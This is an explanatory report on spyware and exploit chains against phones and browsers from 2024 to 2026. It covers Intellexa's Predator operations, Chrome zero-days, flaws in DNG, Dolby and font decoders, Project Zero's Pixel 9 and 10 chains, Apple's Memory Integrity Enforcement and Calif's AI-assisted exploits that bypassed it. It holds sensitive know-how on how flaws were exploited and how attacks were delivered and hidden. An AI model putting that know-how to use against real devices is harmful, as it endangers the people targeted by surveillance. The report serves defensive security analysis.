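Intellexa's list fits the move away from general sandbox escapes. It includes two of the three older examples of such escapes that Charrier and colleagues name, one from 2021 and one from 2023. The list's sandbox escape from 2025 is the Android Runtime flaw. With so few cases, though, one or two undiscovered exploits could change the pattern.

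Intellexa built a framework for attacking V8 and used it with five different flaws. The last was CVE-2025-6554, which someone used in Saudi Arabia in June 2025. By then, V8's sandbox had been enabled for about three years in 64-bit versions of Chrome on Android. If the attack succeeded against one of those versions, Intellexa must also have had a way past the sandbox.

Intellexa seems to have bought some of its exploits. In 2023 its customers attacked people in Egypt with an iPhone chain that used a framework called JSKit. Google's analysts later found the same browser exploit and framework on Mongolian government websites, in attacks they attribute to hackers backed by the Russian government. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) dates that campaign to between November 2023 and July 2024. The campaign later added a chain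 for Chrome on Android, and every flaw it used already had a fix. Intellexa and the Russian group may have had the same supplier, or the group may have bought or copied the exploit after Intellexa used it.

JSKit supports many versions of iOS and can work with different PAC bypasses, so its users can swap parts much as Coruna's developers did. A vendor can also buy a part it lacks, so Intellexa's 15 zero-days are evidence of what a vendor can assemble with money and good engineering, not that one team was able to find all 15 flaws.

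Unlike NSO, Intellexa relies almost entirely on one-click attacks that open a malicious page in Chrome or Safari. A victim who distrusts the link may send it to a researcher. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), which analyses leaked company documents, describes ways around this problem. With help from a phone network, a customer can redirect the victim's browser when it visits an unencrypted website. Another system, Aladdin, shows the victim an advertisement that starts the attack without a tap. Customers can target the advertisement by IP address, which domestic phone companies can supply. These methods let a vendor that has only browser exploits carry out zero-click attacks.

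### Sanctions and a conviction

The attacks continued after the United States sanctioned people and companies linked to Intellexa in March and September 2024. Besides the Chrome exploit in Saudi Arabia, Amnesty International found a Predator link sent to a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, the first reported sign of the spyware's use in that country. Google sent warnings to several hundred accounts that Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025).

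Intellexa also operated through many companies. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* identifies several new ones, and trade records suggest that one of them had delivered Intellexa's products to customers. Google and its partners found others that Intellexa had set up to buy advertising, and the partners closed those companies' accounts.

The sanctions may still have had some effect. Recorded Future, a security company, saw systems linked to customers in Botswana, Trinidad and Tobago, and Egypt stop communicating with Predator's servers between March and June 2025. Those customers may have stopped using the spyware or moved to servers that researchers hadn't found.

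On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, of offences that included illegal access to computer systems. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reported that they face up to eight years in prison. In December 2025 Dilian's lawyer had written that Dilian had committed no crime and had not operated any such system.

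### Chrome zero-days in 2026

*Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Google had fixed eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already using that year. The eighth, reported anonymously on 6 November, was a use-after-free in the code that handles XML, a format for structured data. Chrome's MiraclePtr is designed to stop this class of flaw, so either it didn't cover that code or the attackers found a way around it.

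According to Google's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-125350* (2026), the XML flaw lets an attacker run code inside the sandbox. A flaw that Google fixed in June, covered in Poireault's *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (2026), does the same. In each case, the attackers would have needed at least one more exploit to take over the device. The announcements don't identify it, so we can't tell from them whether attackers in 2026 were still escaping the sandbox through the operating system and graphics drivers.

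*Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Google fixed the year's sixth exploited Chrome flaw in early September. Less than a week later, Google fixed another in an update that repaired 230 vulnerabilities, according to *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026). Attackers were known to be using only one of them. Google was finding far more flaws than attackers were known to use, but it had not found this one before they used it.

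### Better defences or better hiding

Charrier and colleagues offer two explanations for the low number of browser zero-days in 2025. Hardening may have made browsers harder to attack, or attackers may have become better at avoiding discovery.

There is good evidence that attackers hide their exploits. The links in the Russian forum attack worked only briefly, and the page checked each visitor before sending the exploit. Kaspersky recovered the sandbox escape but never the exploit that came before it. Intellexa uses single-use links, and part of its iPhone spyware monitors for crashes and stops the attack if it detects anything suspicious. A browser exploit is especially easy to hide this way because the server can refuse to send it to a researcher who opens the link later.

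However, hiding alone doesn't explain the figures well. Zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, although many came from the same kinds of attackers. Part of the rise came from longer chains and from researchers recovering more of each chain. If they were recovering more, they should also have found more of the browser flaws that chains start with, unless attackers were entering phones by other routes or protecting the first stage unusually well.

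The change in sandbox escapes is somewhat better evidence for hardening. An escape that works on every system is more useful than one that needs a certain graphics chip, so attackers would presumably use a general one if they could easily find it. But they might also be saving it for their most important targets, where researchers are less likely to catch it.

The number may not stay low. Less than 10% of 90 is at most eight browser zero-days in all of 2025, and Chrome alone had reached eight by early November 2026. The two counts may follow different rules, and a single year can be unusual. But attackers could evidently still get into Chrome's renderer after years of hardening. An attacker who has to find a separate way out of it for each type of phone can start with the types the most important targets carry.

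## Image and audio decoders on Samsung, Apple and Pixel phones

A decoder turns a compressed file, such as a photo or a voice message, into pixels or sound. Phones used to run most decoders only when the owner opened a file, but now they often run them soon after the file arrives, so that the owner can read a transcript of a voice message or search their photos. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these decoders can skip the browser and the defences that Google and Apple have spent years adding to it.

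*A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 9 Part 1* (Project Zero, 2026) uses audio transcription as its main example. Google Messages, Google's texting app, decodes incoming audio attachments before the owner opens them, which exposes audio decoders on most Android phones to zero-click attacks. On the Pixel 9, a second process decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable. Both processes will use any decoder on the phone, including those for formats that people almost never send. NSO had found obscure decoders reachable through iMessage years earlier, and newer features have exposed more of them to attackers.

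### Samsung's photo scanner

Between July 2024 and February 2025, six suspicious image files appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files for malware. Several had names that WhatsApp gives to pictures it downloads. Google's threat analysts learned of the files through a lead from Meta, and Project Zero (2025) analyzed them in detail in *A look at an Android ITW DNG exploit*. The files were named as JPEGs but were in DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs from digital cameras.

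They targeted a Samsung service that provides AI features to the company's other apps. It periodically scans the phone's shared collection of photos and videos, where WhatsApp saves the pictures it downloads. The service decodes them with a closed-source library from the supplier Quramsoft.

A DNG file can include instructions for steps that the camera has left to the phone, such as correcting for the lens. Some instructions apply only to certain colour layers. Quramsoft's code should have worked out where to stop by taking the position of the first layer and adding the number of layers to change. It used the total number of layers in the image instead of the first layer's position, so an instruction to adjust only the red layer would apparently have changed the green and blue ones too. The code also never checked that the layers existed, so an attacker could name a layer far beyond the end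 of the image and change whatever was in memory there.

Project Zero writes that normal use or testing should have exposed the wrong sum, and that someone could have found the flaw by hand or by fuzzing. Nobody has publicly explained how the mistake survived, but perhaps few of the pictures the library processed contained such instructions.

Charrier and colleagues call the flaw "both powerful and quite shallow". It was all the attackers needed to reach every photo and video in the phone's shared collection, because the decoder ran inside the service with no sandbox of its own. The researchers point out that this design breaks the Rule of 2, a guideline against combining untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges in the same code. Quramsoft had also built the library without PAC or similar checks. The main remaining obstacle was the random placement of code in memory, which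 the attackers got around by using DNG's instructions to do calculations, much as NSO had done with a scanner format.

The files appeared on VirusTotal before Samsung fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-21042, in April 2025, which suggests that someone used it as a zero-day. Google has not confirmed this, and the files don't prove that an attack succeeded. The attack was probably one-click. WhatsApp is not supposed to download pictures from strangers automatically, so the victim would have had to tap the picture first. Google has no evidence that the attackers had a way around this restriction.

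Samsung didn't announce the April fix and didn't give the flaw a catalogue number until September 2025. Some Samsung models receive security updates quarterly or twice a year, so their owners may have waited months longer for the fix. In September, Samsung also fixed a second DNG flaw, which it said someone had already exploited (*CVE-2025-21043*, 2025). Google counts the second flaw as a zero-day.

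Defenders had good reason to examine Quramsoft's code before the DNG attacks. In 2015, Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero reported flaws in Samsung's image processing, some of them in Quramsoft code. In late 2019 and early 2020, her colleague Mateusz Jurczyk used Google's computers to fuzz Qmage, another little-known image format on Samsung phones. Jurczyk (2020) describes a huge number of distinct crashes, many of them obvious memory corruption, which he reported to Samsung in January 2020. He then built a zero-click attack that reached Samsung's latest flagship phones through a picture message, and published the code. Both attackers and defenders could have read these posts. When Brendon Tiszka of Project Zero examined Quramsoft's library again after the DNG attacks, he found several more flaws.

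### Apple's image and font code

In August 2025 Apple fixed CVE-2025-43300, a zero-day in its code for reading DNG files. According to the security firm Quarkslab, the bug was in how the code handled DNG files containing JPEG-compressed data. WhatsApp then announced a flaw in its app that let an attacker make a target's device download a file from any web address and start processing it. WhatsApp said attackers may have combined the two. If they did, the WhatsApp flaw let them deliver the picture without the target tapping anything, a capability the known Samsung attack seems to have lacked.

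Apple and Samsung used different decoders with different mistakes, whereas in the BLASTPASS case Apple and Chrome shared a library. Knowledge of one complicated format, DNG, was still useful against both companies' phones. It isn't publicly known whether one team found all three DNG flaws or several teams had the same idea.

The CoreGraphics flaw that Apple fixed on 28 September 2026, CVE-2026-86950, was harder to see. Three researchers at Calif worked out its cause in two days, starting from a public comparison of iOS before and after the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026). Apple had changed only one library, making the same correction in more than 20 places across eight functions that draw shapes.

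Before CoreGraphics draws a letter, it calculates the letter's size and reserves memory for it. A font can specify coordinates too large for the number format used in the calculation. One function replaced such a coordinate with the largest allowed value, while another cut off the part that didn't fit. The results differed, so CoreGraphics reserved too little memory and then drew outside it. A reviewer who read either function alone might find it reasonable. The researchers triggered the flaw with a PDF containing a specially made font, through the same code that apps use to preview attachments.

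Calif's file only makes the program crash. The researchers never had a sample of the real attack and don't know how the attackers used the flaw to take control of a phone. Apple's warning of possible attacks covers only versions of iOS before iOS 27. Zorz (2026) notes in *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in "extremely sophisticated" attack (CVE-2026-86950)* that iOS 27 does not appear to be affected. Apple hasn't explained why.

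The attackers may have delivered the file through WhatsApp, but the evidence is circumstantial. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, found the flaw. Calif compared two recent versions of the app and found that the newer one checks PDFs for malformed fonts and stops processing suspicious files automatically. An early version of Calif's post suggested that a PDF from a trusted contact could trigger the flaw when the victim opened the chat, if automatic downloads were on. The current post doesn't describe or test such an attack.

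Defenders do find some of these flaws first. In the same month Apple fixed CVE-2026-86869, a flaw in its decoder for OpenEXR, an image format mostly used in film production. Intruder's *CVE-2026-86869* (2026) explains that the decoder reserved 12 bytes for each pixel and wrote 16. An iMessage could trigger the flaw without a tap, because the phone makes thumbnails and indexes pictures in the background. Muncaster (2026), in *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Zero Day Exploited in Attacks*, reports that a researcher appears to have told Apple before any attacker used it. Nobody has publicly shown that the flaw gives an attacker more than a crash. But five years after FORCEDENTRY, code that a stranger's message can reach contained a very simple mistake.

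### Project Zero's chain for the Pixel 9

Researchers can seldom tell from a real attack how long the exploit took to build, but Project Zero built its own chain and published the times. Phone makers and other researchers had asked the team whether flaws in media decoders were exploitable in practice, and whether anyone but the best-funded attackers could still build a zero-click exploit for Android. To answer them, Silvanovich, Ivan Fratric and Seth Jenkins built a chain that broke into a Pixel 9.

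They entered through the Dolby Unified Decoder, a closed-source library that plays two Dolby audio formats on Android phones, iPhones, Windows computers and streaming devices. A Dolby file can contain blocks of extra data, each with a stated size, and the public specification sets no limit on that size. The decoder rounds the stated size up before reserving memory. For a few very large sizes, the rounding causes an integer overflow, as in FORCEDENTRY, and the decoder reserves far too little memory.

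Project Zero doubts that fuzzing would have caught this flaw, probably because so few sizes trigger it. As far as the team knows, Google wasn't fuzzing the Dolby decoder on Pixels anyway. But Silvanovich suggests that someone experienced with this type of specification might notice the problem by reading the document.

An attacker who exploits the flaw controls a sandboxed process meant only for decoding media. Project Zero's *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 9 Part 2* describes how to escape that sandbox. Jenkins had written a tool that lists the drivers a sandboxed process can contact, and it showed that the media decoder's process could reach BigWave, a driver for hardware that speeds up video decoding. He found a flaw in BigWave that led to control of the kernel. The whole chain used two flaws, whereas DarkSword needed five on any one iPhone.

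The table combines the times for the Pixel 9 with those for a later chain against the Pixel 10.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing to study the Dolby decoder | About 3 weeks |
| Finding the Dolby flaw | Less than 2 days |
| Building the Dolby exploit | 8 person-weeks |
| Writing the tool that maps drivers | About 4 weeks |
| Finding the BigWave flaw | Less than 1 day |
| Building a basic BigWave exploit | 3 weeks |
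| Finding the Pixel 10 driver flaw | 2 hours |
| Building the Pixel 10 driver exploit | Less than 1 day |

The Pixel 9 chain took between 18 and 19 person-weeks, if each figure is one person's time. Seven of those weeks went into preparation that the team can reuse. The total excludes Project Zero's reviews of other audio decoders, which had mixed results. A spyware vendor would also need to support more phone models and hide its attacks. Even so, *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 9 Part 3* (Project Zero, 2026) concludes that a well-resourced attacker can find the flaws for such a chain in a matter of person-weeks.

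Two mitigations that should have slowed the team down were missing or ineffective. Android's public code includes a filter that limits the requests the decoder process can make to the kernel. Several other phones use it, but the Pixel 9 did not. The team estimates that the filter would have added at least a person-month of work. The kernel is also supposed to load at a random address, but a problem known since 2016 makes this ineffective on Pixels. Fixing that problem would have added about six weeks to the team's work, and the team might then have given up on the driver flaw. With both defences working, building the exploits would have taken roughly 21 weeks instead of 11. Neither fix required discovering a new vulnerability. A routine check would have caught the missing filter, and Project Zero recommends checking mitigations for every release. The address problem needed development work,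 which the Android and Linux developers had given low priority.

### A two-hour search on the Pixel 10

The Dolby flaw also affected the Pixel 10, and the existing exploit needed only modest changes. PAC on the newer phone blocked one step, but the team found a substitute after some trial and error. The second stage needed a new flaw because the Pixel 10 doesn't have the BigWave driver.

The Pixel 10 has a different driver for its video hardware, written by the same developers as BigWave. *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 10* (Project Zero, 2026) reports that Jenkins and his colleague Jann Horn found a serious flaw after two hours of reading the code. The driver lets a program access a small area of memory that controls the video chip. It didn't check the size of the area requested, so a program could request a much larger one and get access to the kernel's memory too. The kernel is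 always in the same place in a Pixel's memory, so the attacker didn't have to search for it.

Jenkins had hoped that his BigWave reports would prompt the developers to check their other drivers for obvious problems. Five months later, even a cursory review could reveal this flaw. Drivers were already an obvious place to look, since Google's threat analysts have reported 16 Android driver vulnerabilities used in real attacks since 2023.

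### Months without a fix

Project Zero reported the two Pixel 9 flaws in June 2025, but Google did not ship fixes to Pixel owners until January 2026.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed on Pixels | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder | 26 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave driver | 20 June 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 200 |
| Pixel 10 video driver | 24 November 2025 | February 2026 | 71 |

Dolby caused some of the delay in fixing the decoder. It sent fixes to ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, in September, but the Pixel team told Project Zero that it received none until 8 October. On 12 November, Samsung became the first phone maker to fix the flaw, and Pixel owners waited another 54 days. Dolby probably added to the delay by suggesting in its advisory that the flaw mattered mainly in combination with other known Pixel vulnerabilities, although Project Zero had told the company that it was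 highly exploitable.

Google also gave both flaws a low priority. It rated the Dolby flaw "Moderate" because the decoder runs in a sandbox, and initially gave the BigWave flaw the same rating because ordinary apps can't reach the driver. Each rating relied on another barrier holding, but the two flaws together got past both. Samsung rated the Dolby flaw "Critical", and Google has since changed its rules so that future flaws of that kind will be rated "Critical" too.

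Project Zero publishes flaws after a deadline even if they are unfixed, so both flaws were public from 15 October, 82 days before the decoder fix reached Pixels. The two exploits had taken Project Zero eight weeks and three weeks to write. Two equally skilled people working in parallel could therefore have built the chain from the public reports and used it before the fix arrived, though there is no public evidence that anybody did.

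Google rated the Pixel 10 driver flaw "High" and fixed it in 71 days, the first time a maker had fixed an Android driver flaw within 90 days of Jenkins reporting it. Other Android phones can take much longer to receive such fixes, because many updates need a phone network's approval and some makers issue them late or not at all. Google can update certain parts of Android directly through its app store, but the Dolby decoder isn't one of them.

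Most of Project Zero's recommendations would help even against flaws that nobody has found. The team wants phone makers to stop decoding rare formats automatically. Users would lose very little if phones stopped doing this for Dolby formats, since Android phones provide no way to record in them. Project Zero also wants makers to review how each new feature changes what a stranger's message can reach, and to give media decoders fewer privileges. For drivers, it suggests rewriting the worst ones in Rust, reviewing new ones consistently and making them easier to update. More generally, it wants makers to treat outside software as if attackers had already compromised it.

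### How much skill the attacks needed

Once the preparation was done, Project Zero spent less than three days finding the two Pixel 9 flaws and 11 weeks exploiting them. The Samsung flaw probably also took far less time to find than to exploit. It was a wrong sum and a missing check, but the exploit had to defeat address randomisation from inside a single picture and support seven versions of the library. A defender fixing such flaws can skip nearly all of the exploit work, so in these cases a few days of expert attention to the right code could have prevented the attack.

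The harder task is choosing which code to examine. Silvanovich had studied phone decoders before the team chose Dolby's, and Jenkins spent weeks on the tool that led him to BigWave. Phone makers should have an advantage, because they know which decoders and drivers they install. But Project Zero thinks zero-click flaws often arise because makers don't fully know what attackers can reach. Companies also leave some responsibility to each other. Suppliers such as Dolby often expect the phone's maker to contain the damage from a flaw, while makers rely too heavily on their suppliers' code.

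These cases suggest that zero-click attacks don't always require abilities that only a few attackers have. Silvanovich and her colleagues write that their chain required technical knowledge but nothing that enough investment couldn't achieve, and that the investment was surprisingly small. Still, they are among the best in the field, and bugs they call shallow might take others much longer to spot. In their conference talk *A 0-Click Exploit Chain For The Pixel 10*, Silvanovich and Jenkins also stress that they had to exploit the decoder without any feedback from the phone. The two-hour figure for the Pixel 10 driver shows how exposed it was to people like Jenkins and Horn, but it is a poor guide to how long an average programmer would need.

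Project Zero had much less success against Apple. iPhones and Macs also contain the Dolby decoder, with the same flaw, but Apple's version has automatic checks that stop the decoder from writing beyond the memory it has reserved. By January 2026, Project Zero had known about the flaw for more than six months and had a working exploit for the Pixel, but had not managed to exploit the flaw on an iPhone or a Mac.

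## Apple's hardware memory protection and the first public exploit against it

The checks that kept Project Zero from exploiting the Dolby flaw on iPhones come from how Apple built that one library. Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, covers far more code. It combines new hardware with changes to how the system allocates memory, and it can stop attacks that exploit unknown flaws. On iPhones it protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

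### Separating memory by type

An allocator is the software that gives programs blocks of memory and takes them back. Many exploits depend on controlling where it places data. In a use-after-free, for example, the attacker may get the allocator to put the text of a message where a list of addresses used to be, so that the program reads the text as addresses.

Apple's allocators keep different types of data in separate areas, so message text is unlikely to end up in memory that previously held addresses. Apple added such an allocator to the kernel in iOS 15 and to other programs in iOS 17. These allocators need no special hardware, so they also protect older iPhones.

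The allocators can only separate memory in 16-kilobyte pages, and many small blocks of the same type share a page. So an attacker may still be able to overflow from one block into its neighbour, or replace one object with another of the same type.

### Checking tags on each access

MIE uses memory tagging to protect these small blocks. The chip designer Arm published the method in 2019 to help programmers find bugs. When the allocator hands out a block, it gives the block a secret tag and puts the same tag in the address the program receives. Each time the program uses the address, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, the processor denies access, and the system can shut the program down.

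Suppose the picture program from the first section receives a block with tag 5, and the next block has tag 9. Later the program releases its block, and the allocator reuses the memory with tag 12.

| What the program does | Tag in the address | Tag of the memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the picture into its own block | 5 | 5 | Allowed |
| Writes too much and reaches the next block (buffer overflow) | 5 | 9 | Blocked |
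| Uses the old address after the memory has a new purpose (use-after-free) | 5 | 12 | Blocked |

Apple considered Arm's original design too weak. It allowed the processor to report a mismatch late, which would give an attacker a brief chance to act. It also didn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as the variables a program keeps for as long as it runs, so an attacker could overflow from tagged memory into it. Arm worked with Apple on an improved version, published in 2022. Apple has the processor block every mismatch immediately. Immediate checks reduce speed, so Apple tags only the small blocks that its allocators can't protect on their own.

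### Keeping the tags secret

Arm's tags have only 16 possible values, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16. A wrong guess usually crashes the program and leaves a record, so an attacker trying to stay hidden can't risk many guesses and is much better off finding out the tag first.

One way to learn a tag is to exploit speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but small differences in timing can reveal what data it used. Researchers had already obtained tags this way on Google's Pixel phones and bypassed tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple designed its chips so that the value of a tag has no effect on speculation.

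An attacker might also predict the next tag, so the allocator frequently reseeds its random number generator. A third danger is Spectre variant 1, an older speculative attack that most systems don't fully block because the known fixes slow the processor too much. Apple's measure slows it less and limits what such an attack can reach. Apple estimates that an attacker would now typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code for a reliable exploit, unless one of them happened to be related to the flaw being exploited.

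SPTM, the component that enforces limits on the kernel, also protects the memory that holds the tags, so an attacker who takes over the kernel should still be unable to read them.

### Why attackers could swap one bug for another

An attacker rarely needs a particular flaw. A typical browser exploit lets an attacker read and write the memory of the web-page process, and the next stage works the same way whichever flaw made this possible. Memory corruption bugs are therefore interchangeable, and the developers of Coruna and DarkSword could keep most of their later stages after a browser flaw was fixed.

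A fix therefore removes one flaw, but the attacker still has the techniques for turning similar flaws into control of a phone. Those techniques can take more work to develop than the flaws take to find, as they did in Project Zero's Pixel 9 chain. MIE is meant to block the techniques, so that an attacker could not repair a broken chain just by finding another flaw of the same kind.

### Apple's own evaluation

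Apple's offensive researchers attacked MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. They started with exploit chains that attackers had used against earlier iPhones and tried to make them work under MIE. When a step failed, they looked for another bug that would make it work again. They also picked the more recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive MIE and went through every way of exploiting them.

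They could not rebuild any of the chains. A few bugs still let them corrupt memory, but too unreliably to be useful. Apple published a chart of six real chains, marking the steps that the allocators, the tags or both would have stopped. MIE tends to stop a chain early, while the attacker still has little control. Apple expects attackers will then often have to start again with new bugs, because most of the old chain will be useless.

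This is fairly good evidence that MIE would have stopped the known chains. Apple's researchers knew the design and had years to work on it, which no outside attacker did. But Apple was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check how hard the team tried on each chain. The developers of those chains had also chosen their flaws before MIE existed, so they had no reason to look for ones that would get past it. Apple's work on newer vulnerabilities partly answers this objection, but only for the ones its researchers thought to try.

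Apple also says that an overflow within a single block of memory can get past MIE. If a block holds a person's name followed by an address, an overlong name can overwrite the address without leaving the block, so the tags still match. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare and thinks even fewer would lead to a complete exploit. MIE also isn't designed to stop logic errors, such as the mistake with Windows handles that let attackers escape Chrome's sandbox. Developers outside Apple have to turn on the protection for their own apps.

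A little evidence comes from outside Apple. Elcomsoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones in investigations, reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction program works on chips older than the A19 and M5, the first with MIE, but fails on the current ones. The company attributes the failure to Apple's new hardware protections in general, so MIE may not be the only cause.

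The slow return of jailbreaks, which remove Apple's restrictions from a phone, is less informative. TechSpot reported that the first public jailbreak for iOS 26 took 326 days and worked only on two older generations of chips, the A12 and A13. It didn't cover several later generations that also lack MIE, so something other than MIE must also have limited its developer.

### Calif's exploit on a Mac

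Apple also built MIE into the M5, the chip in its newer MacBooks. Calif, the security firm that later analysed the CoreGraphics flaw, had been exploring whether AI could help build exploits that work despite memory tagging when it accidentally found a way to attack macOS.

Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April 2026. Dion Blazakis joined Calif two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit for macOS 26.4.1. The exploit let someone with an ordinary account on the Mac gain root access, or full administrative control. Calif called it the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with MIE, and handed Apple a printed report in person.

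The team worked with Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model that defenders were also using to search for vulnerabilities. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, and that it helped throughout exploit development. Calif says human experts were needed to get past MIE, which was too new for the model to bypass easily by itself. Calif doesn't compare the team's speed with that of the model or the experts working alone, so it is hard to tell how much time the model saved.

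#### Why these flaws were useful

*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) explained the two flaws in July. Both were in open-source Apple code that connects a Mac to file servers, and a malicious server could trigger them.

The first bug leaked the kernel's memory. When a program asked for part of a remote file, the kernel reserved a large block of memory for the answer without clearing it. If the server reported success but sent no data, the kernel still gave the program the whole block, with its old contents.

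The second flaw was a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. When the Mac requested information about a file, the server's reply included a label for the kind of information it contained. The Mac didn't check this label against its request, so the server could send the wrong label and make the kernel treat a file's number as a memory address. Together, the flaws let the team read and write the kernel's memory.

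Both flaws begin with the kernel reading memory it is allowed to read, not with a buffer overflow or a use-after-free, so the tags would presumably match. That may be why the flaws were so useful against MIE, although it doesn't explain how the team completed the later steps. PAC is meant to prevent attackers from redirecting the kernel to other instructions, but this exploit was "data-only", meaning it changed the kernel's data without redirecting it.

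Apple has not explained why it missed the flaws, but both would have been hard to find by fuzzing. A fuzzer would need to act as a file server and send a well-formed reply to a request the Mac had not sent. The leak also might not cause a crash for it to detect. Someone reading the code could have noticed either mistake, as with the WebP flaw in BLASTPASS.

#### What the test showed about MIE

Calif's result is consistent with Apple's evaluation. Apple reported that its researchers could not repair old exploit chains with new bugs, while Calif built a new exploit from suitable bugs. Such bugs may be scarce. The title of Calif's talk at the Black Hat security conference includes the phrase "the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities", which could mean that the team had many other bugs it could not use.

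The speed is harder to reconcile with Apple's hope of making exploits immensely more expensive to develop. Blazakis and colleagues say it took about five days to get from finding the bugs to a polished exploit. That figure leaves out the firm's earlier work on memory tagging and its researchers' years of experience. Even so, a small company built the exploit within eight months of the iPhone 17's launch.

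Calif's exploit was equivalent to only the kernel stage of a spyware chain, and it targeted macOS rather than iOS. It started from an account on the Mac, so the attacker already had to be able to run programs there. A remote attack on an iPhone would have to take over an app or the process that handles web pages, which MIE may well protect too, and then usually escape a sandbox before attacking the kernel.

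Calif published the two flaws before its own exploit and invited people and AI systems to build one from them. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Suiche reviewed the agent's work but left the technical choices to it. In five days, including 43 hours of active work, the agent found a way to write to the kernel's memory but did not gain root access.

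The main obstacle was finding where the kernel had placed its data. The agent worked mostly in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with little activity in its memory, where the leak seldom revealed anything useful. The agent, which wrote the account itself, thought a busy physical Mac would have supplied the missing address. Calif's team found and exploited the same flaws in about the time the agent spent on a partial exploit. But the team had human experts, a different model and real M5 hardware, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

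#### The fix and the missing report

Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Blazakis and colleagues. The earlier macOS 26.5 update fixed another kernel flaw, which Apple credited to Calif and Claude, but ironPeak, a security blog, points out that the exploit did not use that flaw.

Calif promised to publish its full 55-page report after the Black Hat talk on 5 August. In mid-November, its list of research on Apple products still did not include the report. The July post describes the flaws in detail but leaves out the techniques that got past MIE, which Apple and other defenders would most need to know.

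### iPhones with MIE

Calif moved to iPhones within six months. On 16 October 2026 it showed a series of attacks at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) includes videos of a one-click attack through the messaging app Signal and another through iMessage. According to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* (2026), the victim only has to open a PDF. The attack worked on iOS 27.0.1 and survived a restart, which no jailbreak had done since iOS 9. AI again helped find the flaws.

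iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that the jailbreak got past MIE. So the limits of the Mac exploit no longer apply to what Calif can do. By October it could send a file to a current iPhone and take control once the owner opened it. Calif told reporters that iOS 27.2 closed most of the flaws involved, and it doesn't plan to release the jailbreak to the public.

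Calif's Lockdown Mode exploit requires the victim to accept a PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices, on an iPhone running a version before iOS 27.2. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* that team member Stefan Esser explained part of the attack to the German news site Heise. The phone opens the PDF in Apple's Preview app, where MIE is active only if Lockdown Mode is on. The team bypassed MIE there.

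If Esser is right, people who don't use Lockdown Mode lack this protection in an app that opens files from other people. The kernel and many other processes are still covered, but an attacker could complete the first stage without having to bypass MIE. NSO used a similar gap in coverage in FORCEDENTRY.

The attack also survived an update to iOS 27.2, because it used another flaw in a part of the system that the update doesn't touch. Apple had not fixed that flaw by 12 November because Calif had not yet sent the company the details. It was unclear whether the attack would work on a phone already running iOS 27.2.

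All of these were demonstrations by researchers. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a real attack that got past MIE on an iPhone. Coruna and DarkSword work only on versions of iOS older than iOS 26, which the iPhone 17 shipped with.

The attacks on the CoreGraphics flaw may be an exception. Apple's warning covers versions before iOS 27, including those the iPhone 17 ran in its first year, but Apple hasn't said which models the attackers targeted. GhostWave's missing exploit for iOS 26.3 could also have been meant for the iPhone 17, or only for older models.

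The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that MIE has kept spyware vendors out. The first phones with it had been on sale for little more than a year, and many targets still used older phones. A vendor with an exploit that worked against MIE would also have good reason to use it sparingly, and investigators might find it late, as they may have with DarkSword.

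## AI bug-finding on the same platforms in 2026

Calif's researchers quickly found the Mac flaws with an AI model, and during 2026 browser and operating system makers searched their own code in a similar way. The bugs the models found are a rough measure of how much years of fuzzing, bug bounties and in-house testing had missed.

### Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the most detailed account of such a search. Mozilla's early attempts with models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be practical. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a set of security flaws in Firefox to Mozilla, which then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure.

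The system assigns the model a file, with a prompt stating that the code contains a bug and instructing the model to find it and write a test that triggers it. The model can run its tests, so it can discard suspected bugs that it fails to reproduce. Many copies work in parallel on different files. When the model looks for a sandbox escape, it is allowed to change only the code of the sandboxed process, which simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process.

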